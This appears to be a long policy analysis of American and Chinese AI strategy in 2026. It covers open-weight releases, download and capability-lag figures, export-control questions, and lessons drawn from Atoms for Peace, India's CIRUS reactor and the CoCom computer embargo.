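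Releasing a model's weights can also help it reach more users than its developer has the chips to serve. The Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once it published the weights, other companies could serve the customers it had turned away.

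Running an open model still takes money and effort. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the most common complaint was the cost of computing and infrastructure.

### What the releasing country gives up

If any host can run a model, its developer cannot charge much more than other hosts do. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that keeping models closed has made American companies far more successful at earning money directly from them. Some developers of open models try to recover part of the lost income through licences. Meta's licence for its newest large open model requires companies that deploy it and earn more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) expects many users to ignore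 the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

Releasing open-weight models also gives Washington little leverage, because customers keep the models they download and officials cannot see how they use them. The health ministry could even keep an American open model as a backup in case the United States cut off its access, although it would still be using American technology.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall every copy. Waiting has option value, since a developer that withholds a model can still publish it later. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) acknowledges that users can often remove those safeguards easily.

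Hedlin wants Washington to make safer open models a national priority. Safer models would help ordinary users because attackers would find them harder to hijack. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which attackers could hijack Chinese models far more easily than American ones. Safer models would do less to stop a criminal who downloads one and strips out its safeguards.

### The strongest open models in late 2026

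Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Lambert calls it the strongest American open model by quite some margin. In the same week, the start-up Reflection released Beam, which *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes as the strongest American model under a permissive licence. Without these two models, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

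Muse Spark Open still trailed Kimi K3, released in July, and GLM-5.3, released in August. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, led the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's rankings of open models on 20 October.

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test:

- On a combined ranking of benchmarks, Hugging Face put the lag at two to five months.
- On Epoch AI's index, the average lag was about four months, according to Mozilla.
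- On cyberattack skills, it was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute.

Some gaps are much wider. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Kimi K3 matched leading American models on several general benchmarks, but in tests by British and American government institutes, it was far behind them at exploiting software flaws (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

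These figures are for the best open models, which are mostly Chinese. Muse Spark Open performed between GLM-5.2, released in June, and Kimi K3, so it was three to four months behind the Chinese models. Adding Hugging Face's two to five months puts it roughly five to nine months behind the closed frontier.

### What the adoption figures count

China leads on every count of downloads, but the margins differ widely. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a count of 2025 downloads limited to models in their first year. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford count of all downloads.

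| What the count includes | Chinese share | American share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected language models, November 2023 to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 56% (1.15 billion) | 35% (723 million) |
| Models in their first year, 2025 (The Decoder) | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| All downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 (The Decoder, citing Stanford) | 17.1% | 15.8% |

The shares in the last row are low partly because about half of the site's downloads are models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear country, according to Hugging Face (2026).

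Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers with it adds one. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads of models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer study.

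On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, Chinese models processed 72.7% of the tokens handled by the ten most used open models in January 2026. In August, eight of the ten most used models overall were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But these figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic, so they exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

People download American open-weight models when they are good enough. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of its size and age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. Lambert has an interest in this finding because he campaigns for more American open models, but it suggests that the United States has lacked strong models more than it has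 lacked willing users.

### Who pays for American releases

Companies provide most of the money. Meta and three other American firms planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's figures, although only a small part of that goes to open models. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in the first seven months of the year, far more than anyone else, and tuned many of them to their own chips. Chip makers can profit from free models because people need chips to run them.

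Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in those seven months were adapted from Chinese models. Fully original American models of that size came mainly from Nvidia and two start-ups, Thinking Machines and Arcee AI.

Non-profits such as Ai2 and EleutherAI publish their training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can study or rebuild the whole model (Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*). Their budgets are tiny compared with the four companies' planned spending. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2, about two hours of that spending.

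The government has mostly helped by leaving developers alone. In its AI Action Plan, the White House recognised that the shortage of American open models gives Chinese ones an opening abroad, and Chan suggests paying companies to fill the gap. In summer 2026 Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had published a letter in July asking officials not to restrict open models too early, and it soon had 35 signatories, including OpenAI. 虎嗅网's *35家公司联名：美国AI想开放权重，也想给开放加国籍* (2026) points out that chip, cloud and software companies lose bargaining power if every task has to go through a few laboratories' own services.

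In October the Department of Homeland Security restricted the use of DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement. The restriction should increase demand for American alternatives, but Brand and Lambert ask whether it also affects Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose training has relied heavily on DeepSeek models.

### Release in a slow and a fast takeoff

Open release works best if progress is gradual and copying is easy. A closed model would then lose its lead within months, so publishing it gives up only a short period of extra sales, while the tools and habits people develop around it may last for years. Sullivan and Feldman suggest releasing safe models openly in this scenario.

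If progress is gradual but copying is hard, publishing the best model gives rivals something they could not have made themselves. Keeping the model closed and selling access would bring in more money for longer, and partners would have fewer alternatives to American cloud services. Open release still makes sense for weaker models, particularly those that compete with Chinese ones.

In a fast takeoff, releasing a model's weights could be a disaster. A foreign government with a large inference cluster mainly needs a model good enough to do AI research, and an American company would have given it one for free. Anyone can copy released weights without limit, whereas a chip export has a limited size. The benefits of release would also come too late, since a developer community takes years to form around a model.

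Publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons or attack power grids is dangerous even if AI is advancing slowly. AISI warned that cheap open models with removable safeguards leave defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

This does not make today's releases a mistake if takeoff comes later. A 2026 model that is too weak to do much AI research will not become decisive in 2032. Companies can therefore decide on each release separately, as long as they have not promised to keep publishing whatever happens.

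### Releasing older models

One compromise is to sell the best models as closed services and publish those that are one or more generations old. 孙 (2026), in *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争*, a Chinese commentary, describes an emerging two-track American strategy that uses closed models to keep the lead and the revenue, and open models to compete for developers and standards. Meta already does something similar. It released Muse Spark Open after Muse Spark 1.3 and a few days after its new closed flagship, Muse Wonder. Lambert thinks the open model is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training.

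Most leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. China is considering a comparable division, in which basic models would be freely available and the most sensitive would be kept within the country (Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

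How old should the model be? If it is newer than the best Chinese open model, it may give attackers something they could not already download. If it is much older, few people will want it. Let R be the number of months by which the best Chinese open model trails the closed frontier, and p the number of months of progress that users would give up to have an American model. The delay L should then satisfy:

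R ≤ L ≤ R + p

If R is four months and p is three, the American model should be four to seven months behind the frontier. Lambert and Brand's download figures suggest that p is above zero, but nobody has measured it. Muse Spark Open is five to nine months behind, so it may be close to the upper limit.

A single delay for all abilities is too crude, though. An American model that codes as well as Kimi K3 might be far better at biology or at attacking software, so evaluators should compare it with Chinese open models on each dangerous ability. The calculation also holds only if Chinese companies keep releasing their models. If Beijing stopped them once their models reached a dangerous threshold, an American model of the same strength would be the only one at that level attackers could download.

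Falling costs reduce the safety margin over time. According to Mozilla, the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. At that rate, an attack that needed $10,000 of computing when a model came out would need about $170 45 months later. Much of the fall came from newer and smaller models, so the cost of running any one set of weights drops more slowly. Still, if only well-funded groups can afford to misuse a model this year, many more people may be able to afford it by 2029, and evaluators should allow for that before release.

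Fine-tuning can also make an old model stronger. Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the same base as its previous version, spent far more on reinforcement learning, and ended up with the top-ranked open model. Companies can also do this with models they didn't build. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes how the American company Cursor made an advanced coding model by fine-tuning Kimi K2.5. If further training adds the equivalent of four months of progress, a model released six months behind the frontier is effectively two months behind. Evaluators can try such training before release, but they cannot test methods that nobody has invented yet.

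A fixed release schedule would fail in a fast takeoff. Customers would have little use for a model six months behind the frontier, yet it might be more dangerous than any model published before. The Manhattan Institute's requirement that each model pass an evaluation before release is therefore essential. It also means the schedule is predictable only while models stay safe enough to publish.

### American models on Chinese chips

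Weights run on any chip with suitable software, so a company in Indonesia could use an American open model in a Huawei data centre. China would earn the hardware revenue, and the American model would make that hardware more useful. This is a realistic concern. Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, with a design that makes it easier to switch from Nvidia's, and Chinese cloud companies are expanding in emerging markets.

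The reply is that many of these customers would otherwise run a Chinese model on the same chips. Using an American model at least makes part of the system American, and may affect which hardware they buy next. Graylin reports that DeepSeek and Z.ai already tune models for Chinese chips, and that the Chinese government has pushed some leading laboratories to do so before release. If the most popular models ran best on Nvidia chips instead, buyers would have a reason to choose Nvidia. American open models also address Dean Ball's opposite worry, that customers will run Chinese models in American-built data centres.

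This reply is convincing for customers who have already bought Chinese hardware or can afford nothing else. It is weaker for a government that was about to buy a complete American package, because a free model makes it easier to take the American software and buy the rest from Huawei. Tuning a model for Nvidia chips gives Nvidia only a head start, since Huawei can adapt the published weights to its own chips. A licence could forbid that, but an American developer would have trouble enforcing it against a Chinese company.

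## What Atoms for Peace and Cold War export controls showed

The United States tried both parts of the hedge, sharing and withholding, during the Cold War. From 1953 it offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for promises to use it peacefully. From 1950 to 1994 it also worked with its allies to restrict exports to Communist countries, and many of their arguments were about computers. Governments have since declassified many of the records, so we can compare what officials knew with what they did.

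### Reactors in return for a promise

President Eisenhower made his Atoms for Peace proposal to the United Nations in December 1953. His reasoning, in the Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), resembles the case for exporting AI when copying is easy. He said that the American monopoly on atomic weapons had ended and that what several nations now knew would eventually reach others, "possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower saw a great advantage in being able to start the plan before countries had agreed on worldwide inspection.

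Much of the technology then moved through agreements between two governments. Canada gave India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, under a 1956 agreement described in NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). Canada paid for the design, manufacture and supervision, and sent experts to train Indian staff. India provided the site and labour, and promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The United States supplied the heavy water, and CIRUS started up in July 1960, according to the Nuclear Museum.

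A refusal might not have stopped India. Sarkar, in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, found that France and India negotiated their own agreement on reactor technology in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech.

### Ten years of warnings

Uranium fuel produces plutonium in a reactor, and a country can separate that plutonium from the spent fuel and use it in a bomb. A research reactor is therefore about as dual-use as an inference chip, and it matters a lot who checks what the owner does with it.

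At CIRUS, India mostly checked itself. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records an American official responding to the terms by saying that Canada had no safeguards at all. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two governments would write the report together, and it would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel. According to the terms themselves, limiting the audit this way was impossible, because the reactor would also use Indian fuel and nobody could tell which fuel had produced which plutonium.

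The Canadian diplomat explained that his government had little leverage left. The original agreement contained no safeguards, and Canada feared that if it stopped helping, India would finish the reactor alone, and Canada's reputation would suffer if the reactor then failed. A supplier can become dependent on its own project, as American companies building in the Gulf might.

Signs of trouble followed for years:

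- In 1964 American intelligence heard that India was changing the fuel every six months. As Hughes (1964), in *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, explained, this was too often for normal research but ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium.
- In 1968 Canada found evidence that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive.
- In 1970 the United States told India that it would object to any use of the plutonium in explosives. India replied that it had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose (Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*).
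- In 1972 Canada's nuclear regulator concluded that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. Schneider (1974), in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, cited this opinion in a cable on the day of the test.

India exploded its device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Abraham and Ramana point out that American and Soviet weapons laboratories had coined the phrase. The phrase also let India say it had kept the promise of peaceful use that the United States had asked for in 1956. The United States did not tell India until 1970 that the promise excluded explosives. An agreement to sell chips "for inference" or "for commercial use" would have the same weakness unless both sides defined those words before delivery.

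The test still surprised Washington. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes a White House preoccupied with Vietnam, Moscow and Beijing that gave nuclear proliferation a low priority. Intelligence reporting on India declined in the 20 months before the test. An August 1972 estimate put the odds that India had decided to test at roughly even, though according to a later review, the same evidence supported odds of 60–40.

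This weakens the case for any strategy that relies on changing course later. The earlier real-options example assumed that a government might act in only half of all emergencies. Here the suppliers had a decade of warnings and did little more than issue warnings of their own, because acting would have been awkward and other matters seemed more urgent.

Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment afterwards, but this achieved little. The Soviet Union took its place as a supplier, and CIRUS kept running until 2010.

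### Inspecting the whole country

Safeguards were already becoming stricter before the test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India refused to sign. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the option of a bomb because of China and Pakistan, according to History News Network's *40th Anniversary of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. A safeguards agreement between India, Canada and the IAEA took effect in 1971 (IAEA's *INFCIRC/211*), but it did not cover CIRUS.

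Mazer writes that after the test, Canada and other suppliers insisted on stricter terms. The main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions. Congress was angry that American heavy water had helped to make the plutonium, and passed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978, according to *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*. The Act generally required customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites, including those that used nothing American. The equivalent for AI would be to require partners to report all their large data centres, whoever made the chips.

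Even good inspectors could not account for all the plutonium a reactor made. A declassified paper in the National Security Archive warned that operators often could not predict a reactor's plutonium output to within 5%. A 5% error is half a kilogram a year in a research reactor that makes 10 kg, but 10 kg in a power reactor that makes 200 kg, and the IAEA considers 8 kg enough for a bomb. Monitoring chips has the same problem of scale. An operator would gain very little by hiding the use of 5% of 1,000 chips, but 5% of the 300,000 chips planned for Qatar is 15,000.

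Suppliers were more successful at withholding plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, although they never agreed on a complete ban. In 2004, President George W. Bush asked the suppliers' group to stop selling such plants to countries that did not already have them, but the members could not reach a consensus (Carnegie Endowment, 2017).

### Whether civilian aid spread the bomb

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compared many countries statistically and found that those receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and eventually to acquire weapons. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

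Four scholars replied in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In his own research, Kroenig finds that the danger comes mainly from sensitive assistance, such as help with plants that separate plutonium, and much less from ordinary reactors. India's history fits either view, because India needed both the CIRUS reactor and a separation plant to build a bomb.

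In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller accepts that a civilian programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but thinks two political effects counteract the added risk. Foreigners watch such a country more closely, so they are more likely to detect secret weapons work. The country also has more to lose from sanctions if its power stations rely on foreign fuel.

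A government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor, so some of the correlation in any statistical study of this question may reflect what buyers wanted from the start. Suppliers do not seem to have screened buyers carefully. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann's study of more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000, found that suppliers' political relationships explained who got help much better than concern about proliferation did.

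The argument for making partners depend on American clouds relies on essentially the same mechanism Miller describes. That mechanism works only if the supplier is watching, is willing to impose the penalty, and has no rival ready to replace it. None of these conditions held for India in 1974. They may have held more often after the rules became stricter, in which case Fuhrmann could be right about the early decades and Miller about the later ones.

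### A committee that needed everyone's consent

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, started work in January 1950 with seven members and eventually had 17. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes it in detail. CoCom had three lists, covering weapons, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most disputes were about the industrial list, which included computers and other dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone, so it made every decision unanimously.

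American aid sustained the embargo at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with the East was worth $1.8 billion. By 1955 the aid had fallen to $2 billion and the trade had grown to almost $2.5 billion. A law allowed Washington to stop aid to countries that broke the embargo, but Washington never did so. The embargo list shrank after the Korean War, from 285 items in 1952 to 118 in 1958.

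Members met every week in Paris to consider exceptions. Of the 1,087 requests before them in 1977, they rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Yet it also submitted 419 requests itself, more than a third of the total. American companies led in computers, which made up 63% of the approved exceptions by value that year.

Allies found it hard to tell whether the United States was restricting exports for security or to help its own companies. CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days, and the United States had the worst record of meeting the deadline. Some foreign companies suspected it of stalling to help their American competitors. In 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of a Sperry-Univac computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. A French firm got the contract, and Carter reversed the decision the following April.

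The United States also required foreign companies to get American permission before re-exporting its technology. By 1984 some West European companies were avoiding American know-how for this reason, according to Tech Insider's *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*. Partners who now hesitate to build on American AI models are reacting in much the same way.

### A computer for Chinese oil

The sale of one computer to China shows how competition between allies could weaken a safeguard. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) reconstructs the sale from archives in several countries. In 1974, the French and Canadian subsidiaries of Control Data, an American company, competed to sell China a Cyber computer for finding offshore oil. The French subsidiary won but needed American consent.

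In 1975 Washington refused to let Burroughs sell China a B-7700 computer, which had many possible uses and would have needed strict on-site checks. Control Data's Cyber 172 was just as sophisticated, but officials treated it more leniently because the buyer wanted it only for seismic data. They still asked for restrictions lasting at least three years after installation. China objected to on-site inspection, and France pressed for an answer. The United States approved the sale in October 1976, with one Control Data technician to be on site for 18 months, with limited access to the machine, and perhaps some later visits.

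Gong's account does not show that China misused the computer. But the safeguard came to depend on what the customer would tolerate, and its duration had little to do with how long the machine would be useful.

CoCom's view of which customers were dangerous also changed. In 1969 its members made licensing harder for China than for the Soviet Union. By the spring of 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they were ready to treat China better than the Soviet Union. That may have been sensible diplomacy, but the exported computers stayed in China when relations changed again.

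### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known failure was the sale to the Soviet Union of machines for shaping submarine propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* describes how a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB obtained the advanced milling machines in the early 1980s. Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter and harder to track. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, supplied the machines in a $17 million deal, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Investigators hired by Toshiba found that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly approved the sale, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

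The legal penalties were weak. Japan's three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, so a court could convict Toshiba Machine and two executives only over later shipments of parts and software (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). The political reaction was much stronger. The US Senate voted to ban all Toshiba products for two to five years, including products from divisions that had nothing to do with the sale (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sale ‘Criminal,’ Japanese Says* (1987)).

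Norwegian police then found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*). ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* argues that members overlooked most evasion of this kind and that only the Toshiba case provoked a strong American response. The Reagan White House blamed weak national control systems and wanted allied governments to fix them (Reagan Library (1987)).

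CoCom may still have been worth having. *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, concludes that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap in computing. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* stresses the leaks, arguing that academic and commercial cooperation during détente gave the Soviet Union access to dual-use computing and that the United States has repeated the mistake with China. Both can be true, since a leaky embargo can still slow a rival. A delay of several years was valuable in a contest that lasted four decades, and it would also be valuable in a gradual AI competition if copying is hard.

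### The short life of a speed limit

In 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Deng Xiaoping that American policy did not allow the sale of computers that performed ten million operations a second. An Nvidia H100 is roughly 100 million times faster.

Officials have repeatedly had to raise such limits. When the Clinton administration raised them in 1996, computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Exporters became responsible for checking their own customers. In 1997 several fast computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence (GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*).

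Congress responded by requiring notice of sales to sensitive countries above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In January 2002 the president raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The limit had increased 95-fold in little more than four years, doubling about every eight months.

The earlier formula for turning a compute gap into a time gap also shows how long a fixed limit lasts. If ordinary speeds double every eight months, a limit set at 16 times the speed of an ordinary business computer will cover ordinary machines after 32 months. Doubling the limit adds only eight months. Officials could avoid this by tying the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule to a measure that changes over time, such as a fixed share of the largest American cluster.

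But a moving limit needs good data. The 2002 increase relied on industry forecasts that servers with 32 Itanium processors would soon be widely available. That did not happen, and the auditors called the decision "analytically weak", as IT World Canada's *GAO* reported.

Computer makers also complained that MTOPS, the unit used to measure performance, no longer reflected how machines worked (Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). By 2006 the government had switched to weighted teraflops (GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006)). Buyers could also upgrade a machine after delivery. GAO had suggested judging computers by the highest speed they could reach, or altering them physically to prevent upgrades, but it reported that the Commerce and Defense Departments never examined either option.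 Today, a buyer could similarly get around a limit by linking several permitted clusters.

### How AI differs

Nuclear controls benefited from physical limits that don't apply to AI. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not fall much after the first designs, and separating it still takes a specialised plant. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability halves about every eight months. CIRUS ran for 14 years before the test, which is long enough for 21 such halvings. If plutonium requirements had fallen at that rate, a bomb that needed 8 kg in 1960 would have needed about 4 milligrams in 1974, too little for any inspector to track. A thief can also copy a model's weights, which is impossible with plutonium.

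Frontier models are also privately owned, whereas Eisenhower could offer uranium from a government stockpile. A president who wants to share or withhold a frontier model has to go through a company with its own customers and foreign investors. The computer trade of the 1970s is the closer comparison. Control Data had more than 100 subsidiaries worldwide, and its chief executive complained to the Pentagon about "inconsistent" reviews of its export applications (Phenomenal World (2021)).

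Some of the differences are favourable. Canada could not switch CIRUS off from Ottawa, and Control Data's technician was due to leave after 18 months. A company that sells access to a model has neither problem. The closest Cold War equivalent may be Carter's suggestion to Deng in January 1979 that the United States lease China an advanced computer instead of selling it, which Deng found acceptable. But the computer would still have been in China, so the United States would have had to ask for it back.

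## How China's strategy fares in the same scenarios

China was mostly a customer in the Cold War disputes over computer exports. It now makes its own AI chips and models. Although China trails the United States, its government faces the same uncertainty about timelines, takeoff and copying.

### What Beijing plans and what companies choose

China's approach combines wide use of AI at home, cheap open-weight models, infrastructure sold abroad, domestically made chips and a policy of following closely behind the frontier. It is partly a government plan and partly the result of companies acting for their own reasons.

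The government most directly supports domestic AI use and chips. In August 2025 the State Council set out AI Plus, a programme to put AI into manufacturing, health care, science, education and public services. It aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Those targets would be easier to meet if phones with built-in assistants count. Chan adds that the latest five-year plan makes AI-controlled robots a priority and calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past American-led export controls.

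Chinese companies mainly decide for themselves whether to release their models' weights. Graylin writes that Alibaba released its models to sell cloud services, DeepSeek to attract researchers and MiniMax to build a community of developers. ByteDance keeps its chatbot Doubao closed, which has more than 100 million daily users. Alibaba is debating whether to keep giving its models away, so this part of China's strategy could end without any government decision.

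The parts of China's strategy support each other. A shortage of chips has pushed Chinese laboratories to build models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token or store each weight with less precision. These models are cheap to run, which helps adoption at home and abroad. Graylin expects Chinese companies eventually to sell models and chips together to foreign customers. For now, though, any Huawei chip installed in an Indonesian data centre is unavailable to Chinese laboratories.

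### Whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence

One variable in Sullivan and Feldman's framework is whether China is racing for the frontier or plans to imitate others cheaply. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and see AI as a general-purpose technology for improving many industries. Corporate spending fits this view. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

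That is weak evidence, however, because a government that badly wanted superintelligence but could not get enough chips would also spend less than the United States and tell its laboratories to be efficient.

Some evidence does suggest that China has a crash programme to build superintelligence. The government's 2017 AI plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about reaching AGI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, making it by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). These companies are clearly trying to reach the frontier with the compute they have. But their ambition does not show that the state has a crash programme, and a country can lead in innovation without trying to build superintelligence.

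Beijing's response when it could get more compute is more informative. After Washington agreed to the sale of H200 chips, the Chinese government made companies seek approval before buying them. In spring 2026 Graylin cited remarks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably have taken the chips at once. Beijing seems to have cared more about protecting its own chip industry, although it approved some purchases in March.

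China was probably not racing to build superintelligence in early 2026, but that could change after an American breakthrough, when Sullivan and Feldman expect it to start overnight. Beijing could change its budget that quickly, but a chip factory takes years to build. How fast China could join a race therefore depends heavily on how many chips it already has or can still buy.

### How far behind Chinese models are

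Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from two months to eight or more, largely because they measure different things. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measures the gap by finding the American model that a Chinese one matches. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. At cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

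Other estimates give the gap as a percentage difference in scores. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports one from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence. The smallest recent figure is in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily.

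| Source | Measure | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Index combining many benchmarks, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own set of tests | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Graylin, spring 2026 | None given | 2 to 3 months |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global, April 2026 | Performance of the top models | 2.7% |
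| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Performance shortfall | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Performance of the top models | About 3% |

GPQA Diamond, a public test of advanced science, makes China look closer to the United States than it is. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the best American model 95.5%, but most good models now get nearly everything right, so their scores bunch together. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 80.1%. PortBench is also more trustworthy because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

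Kimi K3 produced similarly mixed results in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 at front-end coding. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Government testers then had it attack a simulated company network, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser component, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

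Estimates of the lag also depend on when they are made, because a Chinese company is closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model. Suppose a company is four months behind on that day and releases a new model every six months. If the frontier moves steadily, its lag grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. If it released a model only once a year, the lag would grow to 16 months and average ten, even if each new model were still four months behind at release. Rival Chinese companies that release at different times would reduce the average national lag.

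This may be about to happen. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, rather than six months, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. For summer 2026, about six months is a reasonable overall figure, with much wider gaps on the hardest tasks.

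### How many chips China can make

Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%, about half of them Huawei's, according to figures Chan cites. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect the share to go much higher. But a larger market share doesn't necessarily mean more computing power. If Nvidia stopped selling to China, Chinese companies would have the whole market, but the country's laboratories would have less compute.

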